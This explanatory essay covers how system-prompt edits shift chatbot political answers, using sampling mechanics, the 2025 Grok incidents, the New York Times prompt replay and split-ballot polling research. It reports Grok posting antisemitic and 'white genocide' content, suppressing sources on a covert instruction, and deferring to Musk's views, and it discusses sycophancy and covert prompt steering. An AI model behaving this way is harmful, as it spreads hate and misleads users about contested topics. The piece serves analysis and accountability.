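# Measuring how small changes to a system prompt shift a chatbot's political and extremist answers

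## How a system prompt shapes a chatbot's answers

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company puts at the start of every conversation with its chatbot. The user usually does not see it. It covers the chatbot's name, the length of its answers, what it should refuse and often how it should handle politics, and it may be anywhere from one line to thousands of words long. Since every conversation starts from the same text, changing one line can affect all of a product's users at once. In the best-known case, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic posts in July 2025 after changes to its instructions.

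Measuring how such a line changes political answers requires knowing something about how a chatbot produces them, and in particular why it may answer the same question differently when asked twice.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary (a "token"), how likely that token is to come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. The pick is a lottery. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it as a weighted random choice, and a setting called the temperature controls how lopsided the weights are. The model gives each candidate token *i* a raw score *z*, and the chance of drawing that token at temperature *T* is

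$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, and a high one narrows them. Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG*, a course from a database company, gives an example with three candidate words. At a temperature of 1, their chances are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, which is what raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce. At 0.5, the most likely word rises to 86.7% and the least likely falls to 1.6%. At 2, they are 50.6% and 18.6%. The order of the three never changes. Suppose the sentence so far is "The minimum wage should be" and the three candidates, from most to least likely, are "raised", "frozen" and "abolished". At a temperature of 1, the model would pick "abolished" about once in eleven tries, even if the prompt stayed the same.

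A chatbot often gives different answers to the same input even at a temperature of zero, where the software should always choose the top-scoring token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. The answers differed because computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other requests the machine is processing. When the researchers rewrote the software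 so that the load no longer affected the order of addition, all thousand answers were identical.

The amount of randomness left at temperature zero varies by model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at this setting one small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, gave a different output about a quarter of the time, and Meta's llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time. Some newer models don't let users change the temperature at all. According to Real Python, a programming site, Anthropic's API, which programmers use to query its models directly, rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, accepts a temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 but ignores it without warning, so an experimenter could wrongly believe the randomness was off. Because answers can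 vary by chance, comparing one answer from before an edit to the system prompt with one from after it is very weak evidence of what the edit did.

### The layers behind a political answer

The scores come from training, which happens in stages. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes these stages for political scientists. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in huge collections of text. It acquires language and a great deal of knowledge, including political arguments of every kind, but it does not yet tend to answer questions and is likely to follow one with another. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good responses, and as few as a thousand pairs can be enough.

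Preference training comes next, and it matters a lot for politics. The developer has the model write several answers to the same request, between four and nine in the procedure Timoneda describes, and people rank them from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well. The raters follow the company's written rules as well as their own judgement. Someone therefore has to decide which political questions have a right answer, when the model should stay neutral, and when it should contradict the user. OpenAI publishes its rules as a "Model Spec" and Anthropic as a "constitution". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", but stating that goal doesn't prove that training achieved it. Preference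 training also has a well-documented side effect called sycophancy. Raters tend to like answers that agree with them, so models pick up a tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe.

Everything so far ends up in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while people use the product. The remaining layers act on top of the weights:

- The system prompt, which opens every conversation.
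- The conversation itself. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six companies' assistants, in which the user let slip a randomly assigned political identity before asking a question. On whether pineapple belongs on pizza, a topic chosen because nothing hangs on it, every assistant accommodated the user.
- Search results and other documents, which the software pastes into the text the model reads.
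- Classifiers and filters, separate programs that can block a request before the model gets it or alter an answer on its way out.

The *model* is the trained network. The *deployed assistant* is the product people use, which combines the model with a system prompt, search, filters and other software. Researchers who test the model alone are therefore not testing what the public uses. The prompts published on Anthropic's *System prompts* page apply to the company's website and apps, but not to the developer interface. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the safety instructions in the website's prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the developer interface with no system prompt.

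Even the model behind the product can change from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a page whose prompt text is in English, says that some questions put to the company's stronger Fable models go to Opus 5 instead for safety reasons. This happens in under 5% of sessions on average. The same prompt mentions reminders that Anthropic may add to a conversation when a classifier is triggered. Timoneda points out that outsiders usually cannot tell which layer produced a given answer.

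### Where the system prompt sits

An invented example shows the mechanics. A regional news site runs an assistant called Harbour, with this system prompt:

> You are Harbour, the assistant of a regional news site. Keep answers under 100 words. On political questions, describe the main positions and do not take a side.

When a reader types "Should our city cap rents?", the model receives one continuous text consisting, in order, of a marker for standing instructions, the three sentences above, a marker that opens the user's turn, the reader's question, and a marker that opens the reply. It then computes the probability of each possible next token, as it does with any text. The three sentences reach the model as tokens like the rest, and they affect the answer because training has taught the model to follow text in that position.

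An editor at the site then finds the answers evasive and replaces the third sentence with "On political questions, be direct." The edit changes the probabilities of the next tokens, though the weights and the question stay the same. The next reader may get a recommendation for or against the cap, since the new sentence doesn't specify a side.

Real prompts are far longer and more careful. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German edition of the same kind of page, has a section on even-handedness. It tells the model to treat a request to argue for a political position as a request for the best case its defenders would make, to close with opposing views, and to be cautious about giving its own opinion on contested topics. Prompts also contain facts. The Opus 5 prompt includes a notice about US export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.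 The prompt explains that the notice is the model's only source on these events and tells it to treat the export controls like any other political topic.

The system prompts that companies publish are also incomplete. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, used in some chats with web search off, but omits the versions for chats with search on. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 could recite rules for ending an abusive conversation that don't appear in its published prompt. When asked where the rules came from, the model cited extra blocks of instructions that depend on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence taken alone, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic says about unpublished versions.

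### Why companies edit prompts so often

To change a model's behaviour through training, a company has to gather new examples or rankings, run the training, and check that nothing else broke. To change the system prompt, it only has to edit a text file. The edit can take effect the same day, costs next to nothing, and is just as easy to reverse. In *Don't Change My View*, a study of how outsiders might detect ideological steering, Kröger and Barkett (2025) single out the system prompt as a practical, low-effort way to attempt such steering, since it needs no retraining.

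Anthropic's Opus 5 page carries three system prompts for the same model, all dated within four months. The version of 24 July 2026 has general advice on contested topics but nothing specific about candidates. On 30 October, four days before the US midterm elections, Anthropic added two paragraphs telling the model to treat politicians and parties of every side alike. If it knew a user's party, ideology or other traits, it was not to answer a voting question by naming the candidate or side usually associated with those traits. Ten days later the company reworded that rule, so that the model "does not answer a voting question from such a characteristic alone". It also added a long paragraph on helping people decide how to vote. The model may now name a candidate, but not a party, that matches the user's stated views, and it will not fill out a ballot.

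The word "alone" illustrates the problem because it can be read in two ways. It could simply tidy the wording of the October rule, or it could let the model treat the user's party as one consideration among several, which the earlier text had seemed to rule out. Finding out which reading the model acts on requires observing its behaviour, not just reading the prompt.

Events outside the company can also prompt an edit. Willison noticed that the Fable 5.1 prompt gained a long passage against reproducing song lyrics within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and doubted that this was a coincidence. Outsiders seldom learn how much testing such additions get. A commentary on Claude's prompts from the technical publisher O'Reilly identified hotfixes throughout the text, but could not establish whether the company adds them one at a time or in batches that it evaluates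 first.

### Why the effect is hard to foresee

A model responds to what an instruction implies as well as to its literal content, so even a careful reader may not be able to predict the effect of an edit. The model's training text came from people who wrote for particular readers, and its preference training rewarded answers that suited the person asking, so any hint about the audience helps the model predict what should come next.

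*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that, under the standard prompts of earlier audits, all six models it tested answered political questionnaires more like Democrats than Republicans. The answers also depended on who appeared to be asking, which is more consistent with a model adapting to the person it infers than with a model having a fixed ideology. On this account, a prompt gives the model information about who is asking and what sort of answer they expect.

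That study was about who appears to be asking, so applying its result to system prompts is an inference, though a natural one. Suppose the news site adds the sentence "Many of our readers distrust the mainstream media" to Harbour's prompt. The sentence contains no instruction and mentions no policy. But in the text the model learned from, such sentences tend to appear alongside certain views, and answers about elections or vaccines could shift towards those views. The answers could also stay the same. Both results have plausible explanations, so neither explanation is worth much without a test.

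Some edits to a system prompt change a chatbot's answers in ways unrelated to politics. The Fable 5.1 prompt contains a sample reply in which the model declines to draw Sonic the Hedgehog and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent the sample request, the model gave nearly the same reply word for word. He wondered whether the example might also make the model mention axolotls slightly more often in general, which nobody seems to have measured. Kröger and Barkett cite earlier work in which typing errors in a system prompt produced statistically detectable changes in the output, but they think such changes are unlikely to affect a model's stance on anything important. A test that flags any difference will therefore flag a misspelling, while a person reading the edit may see nothing wrong with a line that shifts answers on immigration.

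Researchers need a way to measure how much a small change in the wording of a system prompt changes a chatbot's political answers. Pollsters faced the same problem with the wording of their questions. Since the 1940s they have used split-ballot experiments, which give different wordings to random halves of a sample. Any difference between the halves beyond what chance would produce is due to the wording. For a chatbot, researchers write two versions of the system prompt and ask the same political questions many times under each.

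## Grok's prompt edits in 2025 and what they can show

The best-known evidence about prompt edits comes from a live product, Grok, rather than an experiment. Grok answers people on Musk's social network X when they tag it in a post. xAI changed the chatbot's instructions several times during 2025, and users, reporters and xAI itself drew conclusions by comparing Grok's posts from before and after. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, as saying that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". Some of the Grok incidents support that claim much better than others.

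### February and May

In February, users found a new instruction in Grok's public system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He confirmed that Grok had temporarily withheld such sources.

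This line almost certainly worked. It describes exactly the material that went missing, and according to Czopek, Grok cited the instruction when users asked it to explain its answer about who spreads the most misinformation.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is no good evidence, in reply to unrelated questions about a baseball pitcher's pay, a video of a cat and why business software is hard to replace. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to set up a round-the-clock monitoring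 team, and to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

Here too the edit almost certainly caused the replies. A chatbot would not by chance start bringing up South African farm murders in replies about baseball and other topics across a whole platform, and no user had asked it to. But xAI did not release the text of the modification, which could have been one line or a page, so the incident can't show how small an edit can have this effect.

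In the same month, Grok also posted that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. This was almost two months before xAI added the line to Grok's prompt that most people blame for its later antisemitism.

### The first two weeks of July

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that this is true. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", promised to change it, and asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training. On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

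The technology site The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* that new lines appeared in Grok's published prompt at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday. They included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as Grok had good support for them.

On Tuesday 8 July, Grok posted a series of antisemitic replies. It presented a Jewish surname as a sign of hatred towards white people, praised Hitler as the man to deal with this supposed hatred, and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. It also posted graphic sexual threats against a user. xAI switched the bot off that afternoon and removed the "politically incorrect" line from its prompt the same day.

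On 9 July, xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, a launch it had planned before the incident. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that by 11 July, Grok 4's prompt again included the line allowing politically incorrect claims. A revised version of the line called for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

### xAI's explanation

xAI published its account late on Friday 11 July, and it did not blame the line that everyone was discussing. The page *Groks instructies* reproduces the technical part of the statement. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, the company said, it updated some of the software that prepares the text for the bot on X. The update unexpectedly added a block of eleven old, discarded instructions. They stayed live for about 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 the next afternoon.

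To find out which instructions did the damage, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers take out one part of a system, run the rest again and see whether the behaviour goes away. The company named three culprits:

- A line telling Grok that it tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- A line telling it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
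- A line telling it to "reply to the post just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put an engaging reply ahead of its "core values" and reinforce whatever leanings a thread already had, including hate speech. This is plausible, because Grok reads the posts above its own, and an instruction to match their tone would lead it to imitate hateful ones. Any hateful reply it posts then becomes part of the thread too. *No Grok No*, a commentary written within a day or so of the posts, suggests a similar feedback loop, in which a model reads the text it has produced and predicts what the source of such text would write next.

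The line that xAI published on 6 July and the line about offending "people who are politically correct" are different texts that reached the bot by different routes, though they sound alike and press reports sometimes confused them. Willison first guessed that the published lines were the root of the problem, then added a correction on 12 July noting that the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in the prompts on GitHub. xAI had been publishing its prompts there for two months for the sake of openness, but the instructions it held responsible for its worst incident were not among them.

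Only xAI could rerun the bot with its real code and the real threads, so its ablations are better evidence than anything outsiders had. However, xAI did not publish the number of hateful replies with and without each line, or say whether any one of the three lines was enough alone. The company also had a reason to prefer its explanation, because a leftover block of code is less embarrassing to blame than the model or a line that xAI had chosen deliberately and was already using again.

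### Did the "politically incorrect" line cause the posts?

The popular account of July is an argument from timing. Written out, it runs:

1. xAI added the line to Grok's prompt at a known time.
2. Grok did not write posts like those of 8 July before then, and did afterwards.
3. Nothing else that could have produced the posts changed in the same period.
4. So the line caused the posts.

This before-and-after inference is only as strong as its third premise, because any other change in the same period that could have had the same result (a *confounder*) would explain the posts equally well. In the July 2025 case, all three premises are doubtful, to different degrees.

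The time of the edit shows only when xAI published the line. Willison points out that xAI updated the GitHub page by hand, so a line could go live before or after it appeared there. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites a programmer who dated the change to Monday, not Sunday. The Verge warned that xAI might have made other changes that it hadn't published, and according to xAI, it had made one such change by the next night.

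Grok also gave objectionable answers before the line appeared. Between Musk's announcement on Friday and the publication of the new prompt on Sunday evening, Grok repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Jewish executives in Hollywood. It also blamed deaths in the Texas floods on cuts to the weather services by Trump and Musk, which a rightward edit would be unlikely to produce. If the new prompt was already running that weekend, as it may have been, the Hollywood posts are no longer evidence against the line being the cause, but the dates in the argument are wrong. The Holocaust post from May is harder to explain because it came seven weeks before the line.

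Still, praise for Hitler is far more extreme than stereotypes about film studios, and something made Grok's posts much worse on 8 July. Measuring how much worse would require dividing the number of such replies by the total number Grok gave, and nobody outside xAI had that total. The public had screenshots, chosen because they were shocking, and once the first ones spread, people went looking for more. Daily Dot describes users digging up odd posts from as far back as 5 July. An increase in searching looks much the same as an increase in hateful posts, though it can't account for everything Grok wrote on 8 July.

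The third premise fails outright, because a good deal else changed in those days:

- **The old instructions.** They went live about 31 hours after xAI published the "politically incorrect" line and stopped when the bot did. The posts about Hitler date from that window.
- **Other lines in the prompt.** The line about media bias arrived in the same update. *No Grok No* quotes a commenter, Wyatt Walls, who pointed to a much larger edit two days earlier, which removed warnings to be careful with posts on X and search results.
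- **The model.** Walls also read Musk's posts as a sign that xAI was fine-tuning Grok, that is, training it further, and *No Grok No* took fine-tuning to be the likeliest explanation in the absence of a better one.
- **The users.** Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into going further, NPR reports, and Musk's own diagnosis was that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". Posts on X can also carry hidden instructions that a screenshot does not show. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some of the Nazi references came without any such prompting.

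By all reports, Grok behaved normally for people who used its private tab instead of tagging it in public, and xAI said that none of its other Grok services were affected. If the private and public versions ran on the same trained network, training alone can't explain the posts, and the public bot's instructions, its threads or both must have contributed. It is unclear whether the private version had the "politically incorrect" line. If it did, its good behaviour would be strong evidence that the line alone was not enough to cause the posts.

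When the line permitting Grok to be politically incorrect returned to its prompt, the failures people reported over the following days were different from the earlier Nazi posts. This suggests that the line does not produce such posts wherever it appears. *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, another report from The Verge, describes how Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, gave its surname as "Hitler". xAI said that Grok had no surname, searched the web for one and found jokes about the earlier incident. Grok 4 also looked up Musk's posts before answering questions about abortion or the Middle East, although its prompt contained no instruction to do so.

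That is reasonable but limited evidence against the simplest version of the claim, because the line returned under different conditions. The model was new and the old instructions were gone. xAI had said that it would block hate speech before Grok posted it, so a filter may have hidden replies that the model still wrote. The revised prompt also told Grok not to engage with users who were trying to provoke it, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Any of these changes could have masked an effect that the line had on 8 July.

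### One line or a combination

Saying that the line caused the posts can mean either that the line was enough to produce them in any chatbot, or that Grok, as it was on 8 July, would not have written them without the line. There is good evidence against the first claim, but it does not settle whether the second is true.

Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a prompt update at all, because nobody can push other models into Nazism with a small change to their system prompt. *No Grok No* makes the same point about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Neither tested this claim. If it is right, the line isn't enough on its own, but it may still have had an effect, because a sentence that is harmless in a cautious model may matter a great deal in a permissive one. Willison reached roughly this conclusion, arguing that if the edit did unlock the behaviour, that reflects badly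 on how xAI had trained the model.

The same reasoning applies to combinations of instructions. Take only the published line and the old block, and assume that each went live when xAI's dates suggest. There are four possible combinations, and the public saw three of them:

| | Without the old instructions | With the old instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the "politically incorrect" line** | Until 6 July: doubts about the Holocaust figures in May, stereotypes about Hollywood on the weekend of 5 July | Never seen in public |
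| **With the line** | About 31 hours, 6 to 7 July: no reported praise of Hitler | About 16 hours, 7 to 8 July: the posts about Hitler |

Comparing the two cells in the bottom row suggests that the old instructions made a large difference when the published line was already there, which fits xAI's account. Testing whether the line mattered requires comparing the two cells on the right, but the cell for the old instructions alone is empty. If Grok would have praised Hitler just as readily with those instructions alone, the line was irrelevant. If it would have stayed within bounds, the posts required both, and neither was "the" cause. xAI could have run the missing test in an afternoon, and perhaps it did. A timeline can't settle the question, but an experiment that tests the lines separately and together would.

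My reading of the table also treats the dates as stronger evidence than they are. The 31 hours without any known praise of Hitler included a night and a working Monday, before Grok's posts drew wide attention.

### The New York Times reconstruction

In September 2025 the New York Times tried something closer to an experiment. Its reporters gave Grok, through the developer interface, the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates, one at a time, and asked the same political questions under each. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that there were 41 questions, all from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to WUSF (2025), a public radio station, the analysis covered thousands of answers. The reporters must therefore have asked the questions many times.

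The main result, as quoted by the data visualisation site FlowingData, is that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. The answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

The count alone is weaker evidence of a rightward shift than it sounds. If 21 of the 41 answers moved right and 14 moved left, for example, chance would still produce at least 21 rightward moves about 15% of the time, assuming each of the 35 moves was equally likely to go either way. The split by subject is more informative, because random variation would not be expected to move answers on economic questions one way and answers on social questions the other. It also shows why a single average can mislead, because large moves in opposite directions can nearly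 cancel out.

Grok's answers to the same question differed between versions of the prompt. Under the 16 May prompt, it would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. Under the 8 July prompt, it said the number of genders was "potentially infinite". Under the 11 July prompt, which told it not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it said there were two.

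xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts shifted Grok's answers clearly to the left, and that xAI reversed this days later. This is the most useful result about the line, because answers that move right when a line is added and left when it is removed are much better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, although other wording may have changed in the same updates. The line probably pushed Grok's ordinary political answers to the right, but survey questions about taxes and abortion can't show whether it also helped produce the praise of Hitler.

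The replay gives stronger evidence than the timeline because every prompt gets the same questions, by the same route, within the same short period. If the same model answers throughout, further training, that week's news and trolls can't explain a difference between two prompts. The remaining explanations are the wording of the prompt and the randomness of sampling, and repeated answers help to tell those apart. The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without the editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, which suggests that the prompt accounted for much of the public bot's slant.

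Holding those things fixed also leaves out much of what people saw on X. Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, so the May prompt and the 11 July prompt ran on different models, and no single test model can match both. A newer model may follow an old instruction more or less closely than its predecessor did. Grok also drew on posts and web pages that were different by September, and a question sent through the developer interface may not trigger the same searches as a question on X.

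The most serious omission is the thread Grok was replying to. One of the three lines that xAI blamed told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a survey question has no hostile post above it to copy. A replay using survey questions could therefore have looked harmless even with the old instructions in the prompt. Those instructions had also never been in the published prompts, so anyone who relied only on the published history would have replayed 8 July without them.

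## Split-ballot experiments in opinion polling

The New York Times put the same 41 questions to Grok under a series of system prompts, using a method that pollsters had applied to people for more than eighty years. In a split-ballot experiment, pollsters give each half of the sample a different wording of a question, often changing only one word. Some changes have no effect, and others move the result by twenty points or more.

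### Why the halves have to be random

Suppose a pollster asks about rent control with one wording in May and another in June, and support rises by eight points. Something other than the wording may have caused the rise, such as a news story about rents or a June sample with more tenants. The before-and-after comparisons of Grok's posts have the same problem.

Random assignment removes this problem. If a coin toss decides which wording each person hears, then age, party, income and mood have no influence on who hears what. The two groups will be roughly alike in these respects and in others that nobody measured. They also answer during the same days, so they have seen the same news. Pollsters can assign the wordings in many ways. In *Forbid Or Allow?*, a column for CBS News, Frankovic mentions alternating the question from one respondent to the next, using the last digit of a phone number,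 and leaving the choice to a computer.

What the pollster wants to know is something nobody can observe directly. Write $Y_i(A)$ for the answer that person $i$ would give to wording A, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and $Y_i(B)$ for the answer the same person would give to wording B. The average effect of the wording on $N$ people is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[Y_i(A)-Y_i(B)\right]$$

Each person answers only one of the two wordings. Asking both wouldn't help much, because someone who has just answered A will remember it when answering B. But the share of yes answers in a random half is a fair estimate of the share the whole sample would have given to that wording, so the difference between the halves estimates the average effect.

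### Forbid and allow

Donald Rugg reported the most famous split-ballot experiment in 1941. One random half of the sample got the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half got the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow".

| | Asked about "allow" | Asked about "forbid" |
|---|---|---|
| Against the speeches | 62% (would not allow) | 46% (would forbid) |
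| In favour of letting them happen | 21% (would allow) | 39% (would not forbid) |
| No opinion | 17% | 15% |
| Against, among those with an opinion | 75% | 54% |

The bottom row, which is the version Frankovic gives, shows the top row as a share of everyone who took a side (62 out of 83 and 46 out of 85). Not allowing a speech means forbidding it, so the two columns should match. They differ by 16 points with the undecided included and by 21 points without them. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that size, because even with only 500 people in each half, it would put the halves more than about six points apart only one time in twenty.

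Among people with an opinion, the 21-point difference is the share who would neither allow nor forbid the speeches, minus the share who would do both. At least 21% would therefore have contradicted themselves if someone could have asked them both questions without one affecting the answer to the other. The true share could in principle be as high as 71%. People who would both allow and forbid the speeches are presumably rare, but a split ballot can't count them.

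Later experiments have repeatedly found the same effect. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran the best-known series of these experiments, repeated Rugg's in the 1970s. Far fewer Americans wanted to ban such speeches by then, but the gap was still in double digits. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) reports that the effect appeared again in 36 later repeats in ten countries and seven languages.

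The gap between "forbid" and "not allow" does not appear on every subject. Frankovic gives two results from the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. On marriages between black and white people, 19% of respondents said the law should forbid them and 32% said the law should not allow them. On a speech by an admitted communist, 34% would forbid it and 35% would not allow it. According to Frankovic, double-digit differences are the exception.

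### Order, answer options and agreement

Schuman and Presser published their experiments in 1981 as *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. By 1982 there was enough of this work for Kalton and Schuman to review it for the Royal Statistical Society in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*. Several of the effects they discuss come from how a question is arranged and have little to do with its wording.

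Question order can have a very large effect on answers. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should let communist reporters in to send news home. The figure was 73% among those who were first asked whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. People found it awkward to deny the other side a right they had just claimed for their own. Schuman and Presser found the same pattern in 1980, when the figures were 55% and 75%. The effect is less dependable than Rugg's. Silber and colleagues describe a later project that repeated the experiment in 36 samples and found a clear effect in only about a third of them, although the pooled result was strong.

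The answer options also affect poll results. George Bishop, a researcher at the University of Cincinnati, asked people about repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. According to Psych Web's *Other problems with polls*, about a third gave an opinion. When "no opinion" was an explicit choice, up to 10% still gave one. On real issues, Schuman and Presser found that first asking people whether they had an opinion typically raised the share who said they had none by about a fifth of the sample. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) takes from their book the advice to offer "don't know" when you want informed opinions.

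Offering a middle position also draws people into it, usually 10 to 20% of the sample in Schuman and Presser's experiments. *Middle alternatives revisited* reports a follow-up question that asked respondents who had chosen the midpoint whether they were neutral or had no view. The vast majority had no view, and the paper calls their answers "face-saving don't knows".

Split-ballot experiments have also shown acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a statement proposes. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60% did. They asked another group whether they agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and about 57% did. Either result alone would suggest a clear majority for the view in the statement, but the two views contradict each other.

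The General Social Survey contains one of the largest wording effects on record. Its interviewers ask whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each of a list of national problems. Since the mid-1980s, one part of the sample has heard "welfare" and another has heard "assistance to the poor". In the early years of the experiment, about a quarter of those who heard "welfare" said the country spent too little on it, compared with more than 60% of those who heard "assistance to the poor".

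### Why wording changes people's answers

One explanation is that many people have no answer ready. When an interviewer asks about something they have rarely considered, they form an opinion from whatever comes to mind, which depends partly on the wording. People must have formed their opinions on the imaginary Act in a similar way. If this explanation is right, wording should matter less once people's views have settled, and Frankovic gives an example consistent with that. Early in the Iraq war, more Americans called it worth the cost when the question described the outcome as "removing Saddam Hussein from power" than when it said "the result of the war". In later polls the difference was small or absent. The example is only suggestive, because opinion on the war was also changing for other reasons in those years.

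Another explanation is satisficing, the survey researchers' term for giving an answer that is just good enough to get through the interview with as little effort as possible. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) lists some habits that survey researchers associate with it, such as choosing an early option on a printed form or a late one when an interviewer reads the list aloud. Agreeing with every statement would be another. Satisficing should be most common among people who don't care about the subject. But in the midpoint study, the people who used the midpoint to hide a "don't know" were mostly those who expressed more interest in the topic, which embarrassment explains better than satisficing does.

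The two wordings may also mean different things to respondents who are neither undecided nor careless. Rugg leaned towards this view. *It Depends How You Ask*, a teaching page from the textbook publisher Macmillan, quotes his remark that "forbid" makes "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". "Allow" can also suggest approval, which a person may be unwilling to give even if they don't want a ban. Likewise, "welfare" brings to mind particular programmes and the arguments about them, while "assistance to the poor" mentions only the people in need.

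The best evidence for the explanation from meaning comes from adding two words to a question. In 1974, Schuman and Presser asked whether someone who wanted to speak against churches and religion "should be allowed to speak", and 65.8% said yes. When they asked whether the person "should be allowed the freedom to speak", 71.7% said yes, though the decision was the same. Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. They found the effect in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries, which included France, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They gauged how much each country values freedom using a European values survey and the words of national anthems, and the effect appeared only where freedom ranked high. Careless answering alone would not easily explain why the word mattered in Canada but not in Sweden.

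These explanations can each be true of different effects. People can't be responding to the established meaning of an invented law, because it has none, and carelessness is unlikely to explain a decades-long gap of nearly 40 points over welfare.

### Can comparisons survive a change of wording?

Survey researchers long hoped that wording changes the percentages but does not change the relations between variables. Schuman and Presser called this the hypothesis of form-resistant correlations. For example, if the word "forbid" lowers opposition by 20 points among both graduates and non-graduates, graduates will be more tolerant than non-graduates by the same margin under either wording. A researcher could then ignore the absolute figures and trust the comparisons.

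It held in many of their experiments, but not consistently enough to rely on. It failed for the question about crime, where people with less schooling were more inclined to agree with whichever statement they heard, so the relation between education and opinion depended on which way round the statement ran. In the midpoint study, moving the hidden "don't knows" out of the middle category changed the results of the multivariate analyses as well as the simple percentages. A single word in the religion question would also alter the measured difference between Americans and Swedes, because it shifts the American figure but not the Swedish one.

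Anyone who compares chatbots relies on a version of the same hypothesis. A left-to-right ranking of models based on one set of questions and one system prompt is of little use if different wording would change their order.

### One model is not a population

The logic of the split ballot also applies to chatbots, with the advantage that the same model can answer under both prompts. An experimenter can ask a question under one system prompt, then ask it again under the other in a fresh conversation. As long as the product carries no memory between conversations, the first answer can't influence the second. The experimenter therefore observes both $Y(A)$ and $Y(B)$ for every question and doesn't need random halves to make two groups alike. If an edit moves the answer on taxes to the right and the answer on abortion to the left, the experimenter sees both moves, whereas Rugg could see only a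 net change.

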